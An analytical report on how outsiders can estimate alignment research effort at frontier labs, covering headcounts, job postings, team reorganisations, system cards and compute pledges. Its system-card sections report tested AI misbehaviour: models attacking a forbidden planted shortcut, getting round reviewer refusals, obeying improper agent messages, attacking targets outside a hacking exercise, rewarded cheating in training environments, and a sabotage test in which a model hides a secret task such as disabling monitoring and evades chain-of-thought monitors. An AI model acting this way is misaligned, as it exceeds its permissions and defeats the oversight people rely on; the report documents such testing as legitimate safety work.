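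It isn't clear how a headcount should treat the agents' work. Their 800 hours come to about 20 working weeks, but an agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, and how the two compare will differ between tasks and change with each new model. In practice, a count based on team pages would include the people who set up the experiment but not the agents.

Agents probably help labs more than universities, because labs can use their own newest models and have far more computing power than most universities. Headcounts would therefore understate the labs' work by a larger factor, which distorts comparisons in a way that an equal undercount would not. Suppose a lab and a group of universities each have 20 people on an agenda. If agents let the lab's staff do twice as much and the academics a fifth more, the lab is doing the work of 40 people and the universities the work of 24, but a headcount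 would show them as equal.

Agents probably help some agendas more than others. Shah expects that AI will eventually speed up much alignment research about as much as it speeds up capabilities research, if the company is willing to provide the computing power. He reasons that fixing the problems of current models and their near successors is similar to ordinary machine learning. So two labs with equally large alignment teams could do very different amounts of work if one gave its team ten times the budget for running agents.

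This problem is recent. In February 2025, Shah thought that adding people would help his team about ten times as much as adding the same percentage of computing power, for increases of up to 25%. Headcount was then a reasonable measure of what the team could do. By July 2026, the team allowed coding agents in all its engineering interviews, and Farquhar and Shah expected most candidates who chose not to use them to fail. The team had also built agents that report how a safety technique has changed a model's behaviour, work that a junior researcher might once have done.

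Outsiders have little data with which to correct their counts. Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 80% of its code covers the whole company, so it doesn't show how much alignment work Claude does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" for such evidence, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

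*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes several measures that could be tracked instead of headcount. One is the capital share of research spending, which is the share spent on things like computing power rather than on people. If a lab's alignment budget moved from 30% computing to 70% while its staff stayed the same size, headcount would not change, but the capital share would suggest that machines were doing more of the work. To be useful here, the capital share would have to be reported separately for alignment, because a figure for the whole company would mostly reflect the cost of training its next model.

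## Job postings, hiring and departures

A headcount shows a team's size at one moment. To find out whether the team is growing or shrinking, outsiders look at job postings, resignations and team closures, which reveal only some of the changes. Suppose ten people at a lab work on debate. Two resign and announce it online, the lab fills one place through an advertisement, and three colleagues transfer from another team. The public evidence would suggest that the team has nine people, when it has twelve.

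People hired through a colleague's recommendation can be as hard to see as transfers, because the lab may never advertise the job. Departures are easier to see, since people who leave can talk about it and reporters are interested. Public evidence may therefore make a safety team appear to be shrinking when it isn't, although an advertised job that nobody fills has the opposite effect.

### What a posting shows

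A posting is sometimes the most detailed public description of what a team does. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* advertises a job on a team that studies chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The team wants to know when this reasoning is readable enough for a monitor to catch misbehaviour, and which kinds of training make it less readable. OpenAI wrote that it already uses the team's monitors on its largest reinforcement learning runs, and that the problems they find help improve its reward functions and training environments.

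OpenAI has a team on this agenda, and some of the team's work is product-embedded because it has to run the monitors while the company trains its next model. A paper count would miss that work. It would probably also miss some of the team's research, because the job involves publishable research only "when results advance the broader science of alignment". The same phrase appears in at least two other OpenAI alignment postings, so it is probably standard wording rather than a rule specific to this team.

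The posting doesn't show how many people are on the team, how they divide their time between research and running monitors, or how many people OpenAI meant to hire, so it doesn't narrow Arb Research's estimate of 10 to 100 FTEs for the whole agenda. The skills listed are a weak clue too. OpenAI welcomed experience of interpreting chains of thought but didn't require it, perhaps because few people have any or because the team wanted someone with a different background.

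OpenAI's job posting for a *Researcher, Misalignment Research* is weaker evidence of existing work, because the company wrote that it was still "building" the team. That could describe a manager with a budget or a nearly complete group. The team's planned work included demonstrating how a misaligned AI could cause harm, developing tests based on those demonstrations, and studying why safeguards fail.

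The OpenAI posting doesn't specify how the team would demonstrate deception. Researchers can train a model to deceive, which makes it a model organism, or they can put an ordinary model in a tempting situation. The posting is therefore much stronger evidence that OpenAI wanted to study misalignment than that it was building model organisms. A funder who thinks labs neglect model organisms might be more reassured by the posting than the evidence justifies.

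The same OpenAI posting expected the new researcher to write "internal or external papers" and listed "high-impact internal work" alongside publications as evidence of a strong research record. The company evidently counts internal papers as research results and accepts that a good candidate may have published little. An outsider judging the same candidate by their publications could easily underrate them.

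Counting how often job postings mention a topic would not help much in estimating how much research labs do on it. The misalignment posting, one for the Alignment Oversight team and OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* all mention scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. But the Alignment Science team mainly works on getting models to follow users' intentions and report their own failures honestly. All three teams may be studying scheming, or their managers may only have listed it as something a new hire might test for.

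### One project under two names?

OpenAI's job posting *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* appeared on 12 May 2026. The job was in the Alignment department, on a team that supervises AI agents and had recently worked on reviewing code and monitoring the actions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A copy of the posting on an investor's job board no longer accepts applications, which could mean that OpenAI hired one person, hired several or dropped the job.

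OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Oversight and System Mitigations* suggests another possibility, because it describes very similar work in a different department, Safety Systems. Both postings cite the monitoring of Codex as recent work and mention the long-term problem of how increasingly capable AI can be "supervised, constrained, and corrected". The Agent Safety posting is undated, but it calls the code review "former" work, which suggests that it is the later posting.

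The work may have moved to Safety Systems with some or all of its staff, or both teams may exist and a manager may have copied a colleague's text. An outsider who counted both postings would record two oversight projects where there may be only one, but could conclude that OpenAI had given up on oversight after counting only the Alignment department. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* is a third listing, but it repeats the description of the Agent Safety team, so it is evidence of another vacancy, not another team.

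If the work did move, it may also have become harder for outsiders to see. OpenAI wanted its Alignment Oversight researcher to produce publishable research. The Agent Safety posting lists no such duty, and the new hire would instead work closely with Codex engineers to put controls into the product. The posting doesn't rule out publication, but someone whose job is to reduce unnecessary blocks and delays for Codex users will probably have less time to write papers. The same number of people could then do similar work but publish less of it.

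### Superalignment and the 2024 departures

When a lab closes a team, the work may have stopped, moved to other teams, or continued under another name. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024, after its co-leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reports that the remaining members joined other research groups.

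Some of the work seems to have moved to other teams at OpenAI. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left the company in April 2024, said some of those who stayed had joined teams where they could work on similar projects.

But Kokotajlo also said that of about 30 staff who had worked on AGI safety (ways to keep a future general AI from causing a catastrophe), only about 16 were left by August. Goldman names eight people who had left, in addition to Sutskever and Leike, so outsiders can check most of the departures. The figure of 30 is harder to check, because it depends on whom Kokotajlo considered part of the group. Some of the 30 may have worked on governance, as he did. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's safety record to Goldman, apparently without disputing the figure or offering another.

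The 16 may also include only those who remained from the original group. If OpenAI had hired ten new AGI safety researchers since, it would have had 26. That much replacement seems unlikely, since Kokotajlo thought people were leaving because they had individually given up as the company concentrated on products, but his figure doesn't rule it out. His figure also leaves out people working on the safety of OpenAI's existing models.

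A paper count would have been a poor way to detect these departures. Papers the researchers finished before leaving could still come out under OpenAI's name, hiding the loss for a while. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he was right, OpenAI's published work on these risks could later have fallen by more than the number of staff working on them.

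### Reorganisations in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has since reorganised its safety staff several more times, and most of these later changes seem to have moved the work rather than ended it.

OpenAI's mission alignment team existed to promote the company's mission that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI moved the team's members to other teams early in 2026. If that description is right, the closure removed little or no technical alignment research, though Infobae gave the team a more technical role. The separate Alignment department stayed open and was advertising the oversight job in May. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* describes that department's purpose as getting AI systems to follow human intent, even in hostile or high-stakes situations. Someone who read only a headline about the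 disbanded "alignment team" could easily have confused the two.

The mission alignment team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist. By mid-August he had left the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). A transfer that leaves the total unchanged in February can become a departure by the summer, and outsiders are much less likely to hear about it when the person is junior. The other safety staff whose departures Axios lists were also senior, including the head of safety systems and a former leader of AI safety teams. These departures may affect which research gets support, but they reveal very little about how many researchers remain.

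The disputed closure of the Preparedness team is harder to classify. OpenAI said in 2025 that preparedness work was spread across several teams. In August 2026 it denied closing the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin says that nobody appears to have lost a job, but that no single team now has a full overview. The team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

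The work seems to have moved, whichever side is right about the team. Much of it concerned the misuse of powerful models, so a change in the team's staffing would have only a limited effect on a count of alignment research. Departures from one lab also don't always shrink the field. Scandinaro, for example, had joined OpenAI from Anthropic in February.

Even counting closures is difficult. Adnkronos calls Preparedness the third safety team to disappear from OpenAI in two years, but it also lists superalignment, AGI Readiness and mission alignment as earlier closures, which would make Preparedness the fourth. If OpenAI is right, Preparedness was not closed.

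Job titles can be just as confusing. In *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Chen (2026) writes that the vice-president who took charge of both safety and research in July was reportedly replacing the departing head of safety. A month later, OpenAI was again using the title "head of safety", for Jain. It had not previously said that the preparedness work reported to her.

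OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to the technology news site CTech. This may make safety research more useful, because the people who find a problem will be closer to those who can fix it, but it will also make the research harder to count. Axios relayed a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were also in a "messy reorganization". Of these changes, this one is the most relevant to a count of alignment work, but Axios covered it only briefly and didn't explain whether any project stopped.

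### The engineers Anthropic moved

A lab sometimes reassigns far more people than it could hire in the same time. In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, partly because it expected its new Mythos model to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Those engineers outnumbered the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai had found at the whole company in March.

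Job postings would not have shown that Anthropic had temporarily moved 150 people to security work, because all of them already worked there. LinkedIn profiles probably would not have shown it either, since few people update their profile for a temporary assignment. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had returned by early summer. Anthropic did not give the figure until a post on 31 August, so an outsider who then added 150 people to its current security staff would have greatly overestimated the total. If all 150 had spent three months on the effort, they would have contributed about 38 years of full-time work.

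Most of that work was not alignment research. It included removing unnecessary access to systems that hold model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customer data, blocking outbound traffic from computing clusters, and retiring old infrastructure. These measures make it harder to steal a model and may limit the damage a misaligned one can do, but they don't make the model behave as intended. Anthropic also moved some researchers from training models to safeguards and security. Some of them may have worked on alignment, but the company didn't give a number.

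A less conspicuous change that April was much closer to alignment. For about a month, Anthropic froze changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains its models. Some of these tasks rewarded cheating, which Anthropic considers a disproportionately large cause of misaligned behaviour. While specialist teams rebuilt the underlying system, the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic flagged more than a tenth of the environments in use for problems ranging from rewarding cheating to being broken. It did not say how many staff were involved, and an engineer who spent the month repairing environments would have kept the same job title.

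## What the labs report about their own safety work

System cards, risk reports and similar documents describe a good deal of work that a count of papers or team pages would miss. They show which problems staff studied and often what they found, but give much less information about how many people did the work or how much computing power it used.

### Five kinds of document

Each kind of document has its own purpose, which determines what an outsider can learn from it.

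| Document | Work described | People | Computing power | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Tests and some training methods, for one model | Outside testers, rarely staff numbers | Occasional remarks | Detailed scores |
| Risk report | Evidence for claims about danger | Rarely | Rarely | Detailed, with redactions |
| Safety roadmap | Plans | Rarely | Rarely | None yet |
| Incident report | The failure and the response to it | Sometimes | Rarely | Findings about one event |
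| Research blog | One project or several | Authors' names, not their time | Sometimes | Like a short paper |

Risk reports are hard to use in a count because labs don't organise them by research agenda. Anthropic's August 2026 report arranges its chapter on misalignment around eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One supporting claim rests on the company's experience with "adversarially-designed training processes", which sounds like research on model organisms under another name. An appendix covers automated monitoring of how staff use the models, tests of that monitoring, and sandboxes that limit what a model can reach. Much of this is control research, but someone searching the headings for "control" wouldn't find it.

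Incident reports sometimes include staff numbers because the response was unusual, and Anthropic's post about the 150 engineers it moved is the clearest example. Other posts barely mention work that must have taken some effort. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that "retrospective testing" suggested its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That testing meant working out what the agents did and checking it against the safeguards, but the post covers it in half a sentence.

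The documents also overlap, so counting them would count some of the same work twice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, refers readers to the August risk report for the company's overall view of alignment risk. OpenAI released the opening section of its Astra card as a separate web page, *Safety overview* (2026).

### The alignment work in the Astra card

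OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published on 3 September, has long sections on alignment and on monitorability (how easily a monitor can catch the model misbehaving). The table lists the main work OpenAI did for these sections, with results for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column shows whether the card's reference list includes a paper on the work.

| Work | Result, from Sol to Astra | Paper cited |
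|---|---|---|
| Training the model to apply OpenAI's written rules for its behaviour | No separate result | No |
| Testing whether it accepts a refusal from an automated reviewer | Attempts to get round the refusal fell from 5% to 0% | No |
| Testing whether it respects warnings | Violations fell from 64% to 19% | No |
| Planting a forbidden shortcut in very hard hacking tasks | Attacks on the shortcut fell from 55.4% to 0% | No |
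| Testing honesty about coding work and a missing search tool | Failures fell to about a quarter and a tenth | No |
| Testing for unintended harm in office tasks | Harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 3.4% | No |
| Studying unwanted contact between agents | Obeying a message board's improper instructions fell from 52% to 0% | No |
| Replaying real coding tasks from inside OpenAI | Serious flags fell from 73 to 34 | No |
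| Checking whether it reasons about its graders and monitors | Mixed | No |
| Measuring how much its chain of thought reveals | Generally less | Yes |
| Measuring its control over its chain of thought | Success rose from 16.1% to 60.9% at one length | Yes |
| Testing hidden sabotage in a copy of OpenAI's systems | Better at evading monitors that see only the chain of thought | No |

Ten of the twelve rows have no paper in the reference list, and the alignment section cites no papers. Papers on this work may still exist, since a system card isn't a literature review, and OpenAI may publish some of it later. But a person who counted only the cited papers would find the research on chains of thought and miss almost everything else.

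Some of the missing work is substantial. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex. It kept each conversation up to the last step and had both models continue from there. Another model, which could run code in a reconstructed workspace, simulated the responses of the tools they tried to use. A monitor then graded each continuation for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

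OpenAI also checked whether the simulation was realistic. It showed a judge model a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. A university group that built such a simulation would surely write a paper about it. Delaney and colleagues' survey would have left out OpenAI's work.

The planted shortcut is a smaller project but still a proper experiment. OpenAI chose some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic test of hacking ability, and hid a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. The test measures whether a model that keeps failing at the real task will attack the easier target instead, and Sol often did. OpenAI developed the test after the Hugging Face attack, in which similar problems were central, and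 says it did not train Astra on tasks built to imitate the test.

The card is most useful as a check on the smallest categories in paper counts. It covers multi-agent safety and control, neither of which had any papers in the 2024 survey. OpenAI searched Sol's reasoning on the shortcut tasks and found that 43% of a sample included speculation about other agents it might contact, compared with under 4% for Astra. The company also built a simulated message board full of improper requests, such as requests to disclose private information, and recorded which models replied or obeyed.

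For the sabotage test, a piece of control research, OpenAI rebuilt parts of its own systems in isolation. It gave the model an ordinary coding task and a secret second task, such as disabling monitoring or transferring protected model weights, and told it to hide the second from the monitors. Astra got past the monitor much more often than Sol did when the monitor had access only to the model's chain of thought. Astra almost never got past a sensitive monitor with access to everything.

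Outsiders can learn little from either project about the size of the agenda inside OpenAI. The agent-contact work covers one kind of failure, and OpenAI acknowledges that the work doesn't measure how often agents working for the same user contact each other, a behaviour the company had noticed internally. A funder can conclude that some work was done, but can't tell whether it took two engineers or twenty.

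### Headings are no better than papers

Counting headings in system cards instead of papers would be a poor way to estimate research effort, because how much space a lab gives a piece of work has little to do with how much labour went into it.

OpenAI describes its alignment training in one paragraph of the same card. It says the training spans the company's "entire training stack", with improvements ranging from choosing data at the start of training to grading answers near the end. Many people may have worked on this. The test with the missing search tool has its own heading and chart, although OpenAI calls it "very simple". An outside estimate of research effort based on counting headings would give both the same weight.

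A card can also include work that the lab didn't do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a new test for Astra in which a model faces a hard hacking exercise with internet access that appears to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 simulated runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, spent three days testing Astra. Someone who credited every experiment in the card to OpenAI would overestimate the lab's effort and might count the same work again at the institute and at Apollo.

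Differences in openness make comparisons between labs even less reliable. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi compared that model's 150-page card with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro. Google described several tests without giving the results, and Anthropic sometimes did the same despite the length of its card. Google may have done less testing, or it may have done just as much and reported less.

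### The alignment work behind Opus 5.5

Anthropic's main alignment test for Opus 5.5 was an automated behavioural audit that put the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it scored better than any other model the company had tested. Anthropic also extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. The outside groups METR and Frontier Design tested the model before its release.

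Some of the auditing method is already public through Petri, the company's open-source tool. The company is less likely to publish a paper on the new scenarios. Writing an impossible task and checking whether a model says it can't complete it is useful work, but it extends an existing test and mainly serves to decide whether one product is ready. Testing the next model will require new scenarios, since the old ones may no longer be difficult or may be in the training data.

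This kind of testing also spans several research agendas. Anthropic's alignment assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, covered reward hacking, the ability to sabotage, and awareness of being tested, all in a single assessment. A person who built the test scenarios could reasonably be counted under evaluations, control or honesty, and the published scores don't show how the team divided its time among these areas.

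In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reports that its "internal measures" do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, so the company must keep some record of how quickly its research moves. The measures cover AI development in general and may not separate out alignment, but they suggest that a lab could produce better figures on effort than outsiders can.

### What the cards leave out

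OpenAI gives no staff numbers in the alignment section of the Astra card, not even for the whole department. It reports that a simulation produced 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra, but not how many people built the simulation.

The labs report slightly more about computing power. OpenAI says that it monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers for misalignment, "with significant compute cost", but it gives no figure in its overview. A figure wouldn't directly measure research effort, because monitoring grows with customer use. If that use doubled, OpenAI would need about twice as much computing power for monitoring, even if it did no more research.

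Labs do report some bad results about their own models. OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought is less useful than Sol's for catching misbehaviour, and that it can't yet explain why Astra has gained so much control over what it writes there. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra set off more flags than Sol for credential searches, but fewer overall. Anthropic reports that in one set of tests, run without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model it evaluated.

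The failures described in a model card are failures of the model. A count of research effort would also have to include failed research projects, which a lab has little reason to mention in a card for a finished model.

The Astra card comes closest to reporting such work when it discusses the model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it did not directly reward or punish the model to any significant degree for what it wrote there, and "quite confident" that changes to the model's design don't explain the difference. Ruling out an explanation can take weeks of checking old training runs or doing new ones that differ in a single respect. The card gives each result one sentence and doesn't describe the method, so we can't tell whether the work took an afternoon or a month.

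OpenAI also keeps a longer internal report on its safeguards and publishes only a summary, partly because the full version could help attackers. Its card therefore probably understates work on filters and misuse more than work on honesty tests.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Computing power is the only input to alignment research about which a frontier lab has made a famous promise. In July 2023, OpenAI announced its superalignment team and said it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the team's problem over the next four years. The promise attracted attention because the figure seemed to show how seriously the company took the work.

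When the team's co-leader Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more processors and that the team had never come close to receiving the promised 20%. The sources were anonymous and some may have left on bad terms, but their accounts fit what Leike said publicly. OpenAI has never published how much computing power the team used.

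An estimate of alignment effort that used "20% of OpenAI's compute" would therefore have been badly wrong. The figure would have been misleading even if OpenAI had kept its promise, because the promise covered 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, not of any it secured later. If a company has secured 100 units of compute when it makes such a promise and has 1,000 two years later, the promised 20 units are only 2% of its total.

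The promise also didn't say when the team would get its share. Five units a year for four years would satisfy it, and so would 20 units in the final year, but under the second schedule the team couldn't do much in the first three years.

A pledge of compute records what a company intends to provide, not how much its staff used or what they used it for. To measure alignment compute, a lab would have to log each project's processor hours and then decide which projects count, which is harder. If it included the monitoring of every customer's conversations, or all the post-training that makes its model more honest, it might reach 20% without running any extra experiments. The same lab might be at 1% if it counted only research on superintelligence.

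Computing power is also a poor substitute for headcount when comparing research agendas. A theorist working on debate may need almost none, while a colleague replaying tens of thousands of coding tasks needs a lot. Measuring a team's share of computing power would be most useful for tracking that team over time, using the same measurement rules each year.

### What laws and ratings require

Three sets of rules now require frontier labs to report on safety, but outsiders would not learn from these reports how many people work on a given research agenda.

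California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act likewise focuses on safety plans and incidents. Neither law requires a company to disclose how many safety researchers it employs.

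The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer. Companies can use it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to giving the people who manage severe risks enough staff, money and computing power, but they don't have to publish how much they provide. They also agree to document the computing power used to train a model. That amount is much larger than the computing power used for alignment research and reveals almost nothing about it.

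The rules are reasonable for their purpose. A regulator mainly wants to know whether a model is dangerous and whether the company has a plan, and ten good engineers may reduce the danger more than fifty mediocre ones. Requiring companies to report headcount could also encourage them to relabel staff. Frontier labs already have some reason to do this, since a larger safety staff makes them look better.

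The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. It uses public documents and a voluntary questionnaire, which can cover information the law doesn't require companies to disclose. This is a sensible way to get unpublished information, but companies with large safety teams have more reason to report their team's size than companies with small ones, so the average answer will probably be too high. A grade for a whole company also can't be broken down by research area, such as debate, control and interpretability.

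### What embedded evaluators might see

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies. They could learn far more about research effort than system card readers can, but what they learn will depend on what the labs ask them to examine.

Most outside evaluators have so far seen a model or a document, not the organisation behind it. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought on only two of them. It couldn't read Sol's chain of thought at all, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of an older model. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. It could make that useful judgement about the model without knowing how many people at OpenAI work on alignment.

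METR's latest review for Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was narrower in a different way because it relied entirely on the company's internal version of the August report. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements to give evaluators more access, and they expect different terms in future.

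An evaluator working inside the company would learn a lot incidentally. Someone checking a claim about internal monitoring has to talk to the engineers who run it, and would soon find out whether there are three of them or thirty. Staffing may also be relevant to the risk. If one overworked person reads all the alerts from a monitor, the monitor offers less protection than its test scores suggest, and an evaluator should report that.

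Evaluators can judge whether this year's model is safe to release without knowing how many people work on debate. They will therefore see more of the effort on agendas that protect current models, such as monitoring and control, than of the effort on long-term research, which includes several of the agendas that outsiders are most likely to call neglected. Evaluators who do learn how many people work on each agenda may also have to keep the figures confidential.

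Adding a question about effort to the evaluators' terms would help. They could ask each research lead how many full-time equivalents worked on a short list of agendas in the past year, check a few answers against project records, and publish ranges such as "10 to 25". This would take days rather than months and reveal very little about methods. The main difficulty would be getting two competing companies to use the same list.

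### How governments count research that firms don't publish

Most industrial research never appears in a journal, but governments still have decent figures for it because they ask the companies. In the United States, the Census Bureau runs an annual survey of business research and development for the government's science statistics agency. The law requires companies that receive it to report what they spent on research and how many people worked on it. The government then publishes totals without revealing any one company's answers.

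A survey of research spending counts a firm's work whether or not the firm publishes it. A drug company that abandons a compound after three years reports the salaries for all three, so the survey includes the kind of failed work that papers and system cards leave out.

Statisticians have also dealt with a problem similar to that of research embedded in product work. The *Frascati Manual*, the OECD's guide to measuring research, counts work as research only if it is new, creative and uncertain in its outcome, among other conditions. It classifies work that also helps to make a product by its main purpose. The work counts if the team is still trying to make technical improvements, but generally not if the product is largely settled and the team is preparing it for production.

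This rule would settle some cases in a frontier lab. It would include developing a new way to train honesty but exclude rerunning last month's tests on a slightly changed model. It would not settle cases where one change makes a model both more honest and more useful, because people could disagree about the main purpose. A survey of alignment research would do better to list such work separately, so that readers could include all, none or some of it.

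A survey by agenda would also need a fixed list of agendas, with written examples of each. Managers would have to divide each person's time among the agendas, as Ruth's manager would divide hers between honesty and model organisms, and report computing power separately for research, training and monitoring. None of this requires timesheets. A manager's estimate of how ten people spent the past year would be imperfect, but much better than an outsider's guess from their job titles.

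Confidentiality would be harder to protect than in an ordinary industry, where a published total may combine figures from hundreds of firms. Suppose three labs have 20, 8 and 2 people working on debate, and the survey reports a total of 30. The first lab can subtract its own 20 to learn that the other two have 10 between them. If only two labs worked on debate, each could calculate the other's number. Statistical agencies withhold figures when a few firms dominate a category, but following that rule for alignment research could mean withholding nearly every figure of interest.

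Reporting ranges would help, as would a delay of a year or two, since rivals gain less from old staffing information. The survey could also combine labs, universities and nonprofits into one total for each agenda. That would hide the labs' share, which many readers want to know, but a funder choosing between debate and interpretability needs the total more.

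## Whether labs quietly cover areas that outsiders call neglected

On 12 June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett published *PSA*, whose title says that almost nobody works on alignment. Their first list consisted of the Alignment Research Center, "probably" Sequent, and some scattered people at universities or working independently, with no frontier labs.

The current version of *PSA* makes a narrower claim than the first. Its title now says that almost nobody is "directly" working on "superintelligent" alignment. Where the first version listed "the people who work on alignment", the new one lists those "who we know of". It also adds parts of Google DeepMind, for some of its debate work and for agent foundations, which tries to define concepts such as agency and optimisation mathematically. The last item is two question marks.

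Nguyen and Barnett wrote the post quickly, after talking to someone who assumed that much of the safety community was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They may have forgotten DeepMind. Readers soon suggested other groups, including MIRI, two small groups called CORAL and Softmax, and teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI that work on alignment "to some degree". If two people who work in AI safety can leave out publicly known groups, a lab's absence from their list is weak evidence that it has no team on the problem.

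The commenter who estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work used a wider definition, which included interpretability, methods for supervising AI, and research on how training for honesty generalises. Even so, the estimate is lower than Arb Research's rough figure of more than 500 FTEs for iterative alignment alone. The commenter was counting people who do research, so the estimate probably leaves out most post-training staff.

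### Three ways to read the silence

Some people think the labs cover much more than outsiders can see, and their best evidence is product work. Staff who train a commercial model to be honest have to decide how to reward a true answer when the grader can't tell whether it is true, which is a central problem in scalable oversight. Lab staff also have stronger models and more computing power than any university, and they are usually the first to see a new kind of failure. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues that labs can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve. If he is right, every release involves useful alignment work, and most of it never appears in a paper.

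Others think the gaps are real, because labs do the work that helps them sell or release models. Even conscientious employees could leave harder problems untouched. An engineer who must fix the current model by next month will choose the easiest method that works, and it may work only because the model is still weak. One commenter under *PSA* suggested this as a likely reason for the authors' narrow list, without fully accepting it. Commercial secrecy is also a poor explanation for missing papers on a subject with no commercial use, so a lack of papers there may well mean that few people are working on it.

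Commercial pressure can affect how a lab designs its models as well as what research it chooses. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that a recent change lets OpenAI's models think for longer between written steps, which may make their reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI has a team studying this kind of legibility, so staffing a problem doesn't mean the company will act on that team's concerns when it designs its models.

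A more cautious view is that outsiders can't tell which account is right and should give wide ranges in their estimates. Labs have reason both to do commercially valuable research and to hide it, so a low paper count on such a subject could mean that a lab does little work on it, or that it does a lot and hides most of it. People who are confident either way are relying on a theory of how companies behave.

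This caution makes sense for some agendas and not others. Labs almost certainly do more honesty work than they publish, while the shortage of work on agent foundations is probably real. Multi-agent safety is harder to judge. An outsider who gives all three the same wide range of estimates ignores useful evidence about why labs do the work and hide it.

### What a full staff list would settle

If every frontier lab released a list of its employees and how each had spent the past year, the lists would answer some of the questions in the argument over *PSA* but not others.

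| Question | Would the list settle it? |
|---|---|
| Do Anthropic and OpenAI have people working on methods meant for superintelligent AI? | Mostly |
| How many people at Google DeepMind work on agent foundations? | Yes |
| Does making current models honest count as alignment work? | No, people would still define it differently |
| If debate counts, should other work on current models count too? | No, for the same reason |
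| Will methods that work on current models work on superintelligent ones? | No, this needs research and may stay uncertain until such models exist |

How much work counts depends heavily on the definition, as DeepMind's research on debate shows. One commenter couldn't see why Nguyen and Barnett had included it while leaving out so much other work on current models. The commenter argued that debate is a way of generating rewards for training, that it isn't enough to align a model without doubtful assumptions or some further technique, and that it would stop working if models became capable enough. Anyone who includes debate should therefore have a reason for excluding, say, research on supervising coding agents.

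Another commenter pointed out that "superintelligent alignment" could mean finding methods that work at any level of capability, or finding methods good enough for the earliest superintelligent systems, which would then help align their successors. Very few people work on the first, more ambitious goal, but many more work on the second, because much of the labs' work on current and next-generation models is meant to lead to such methods.

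The commenter who counted a few hundred people disagreed with the authors' count, but also thought there had been much more investment in incremental improvements than in methods that could scale indefinitely, and wanted to see more of the latter. The commenter rejected the idea that incremental work isn't alignment or won't help. Both sides still seem to agree that few people are working on indefinitely scalable methods, and a funder interested in those methods could act on that without deciding who used the word "alignment" correctly.

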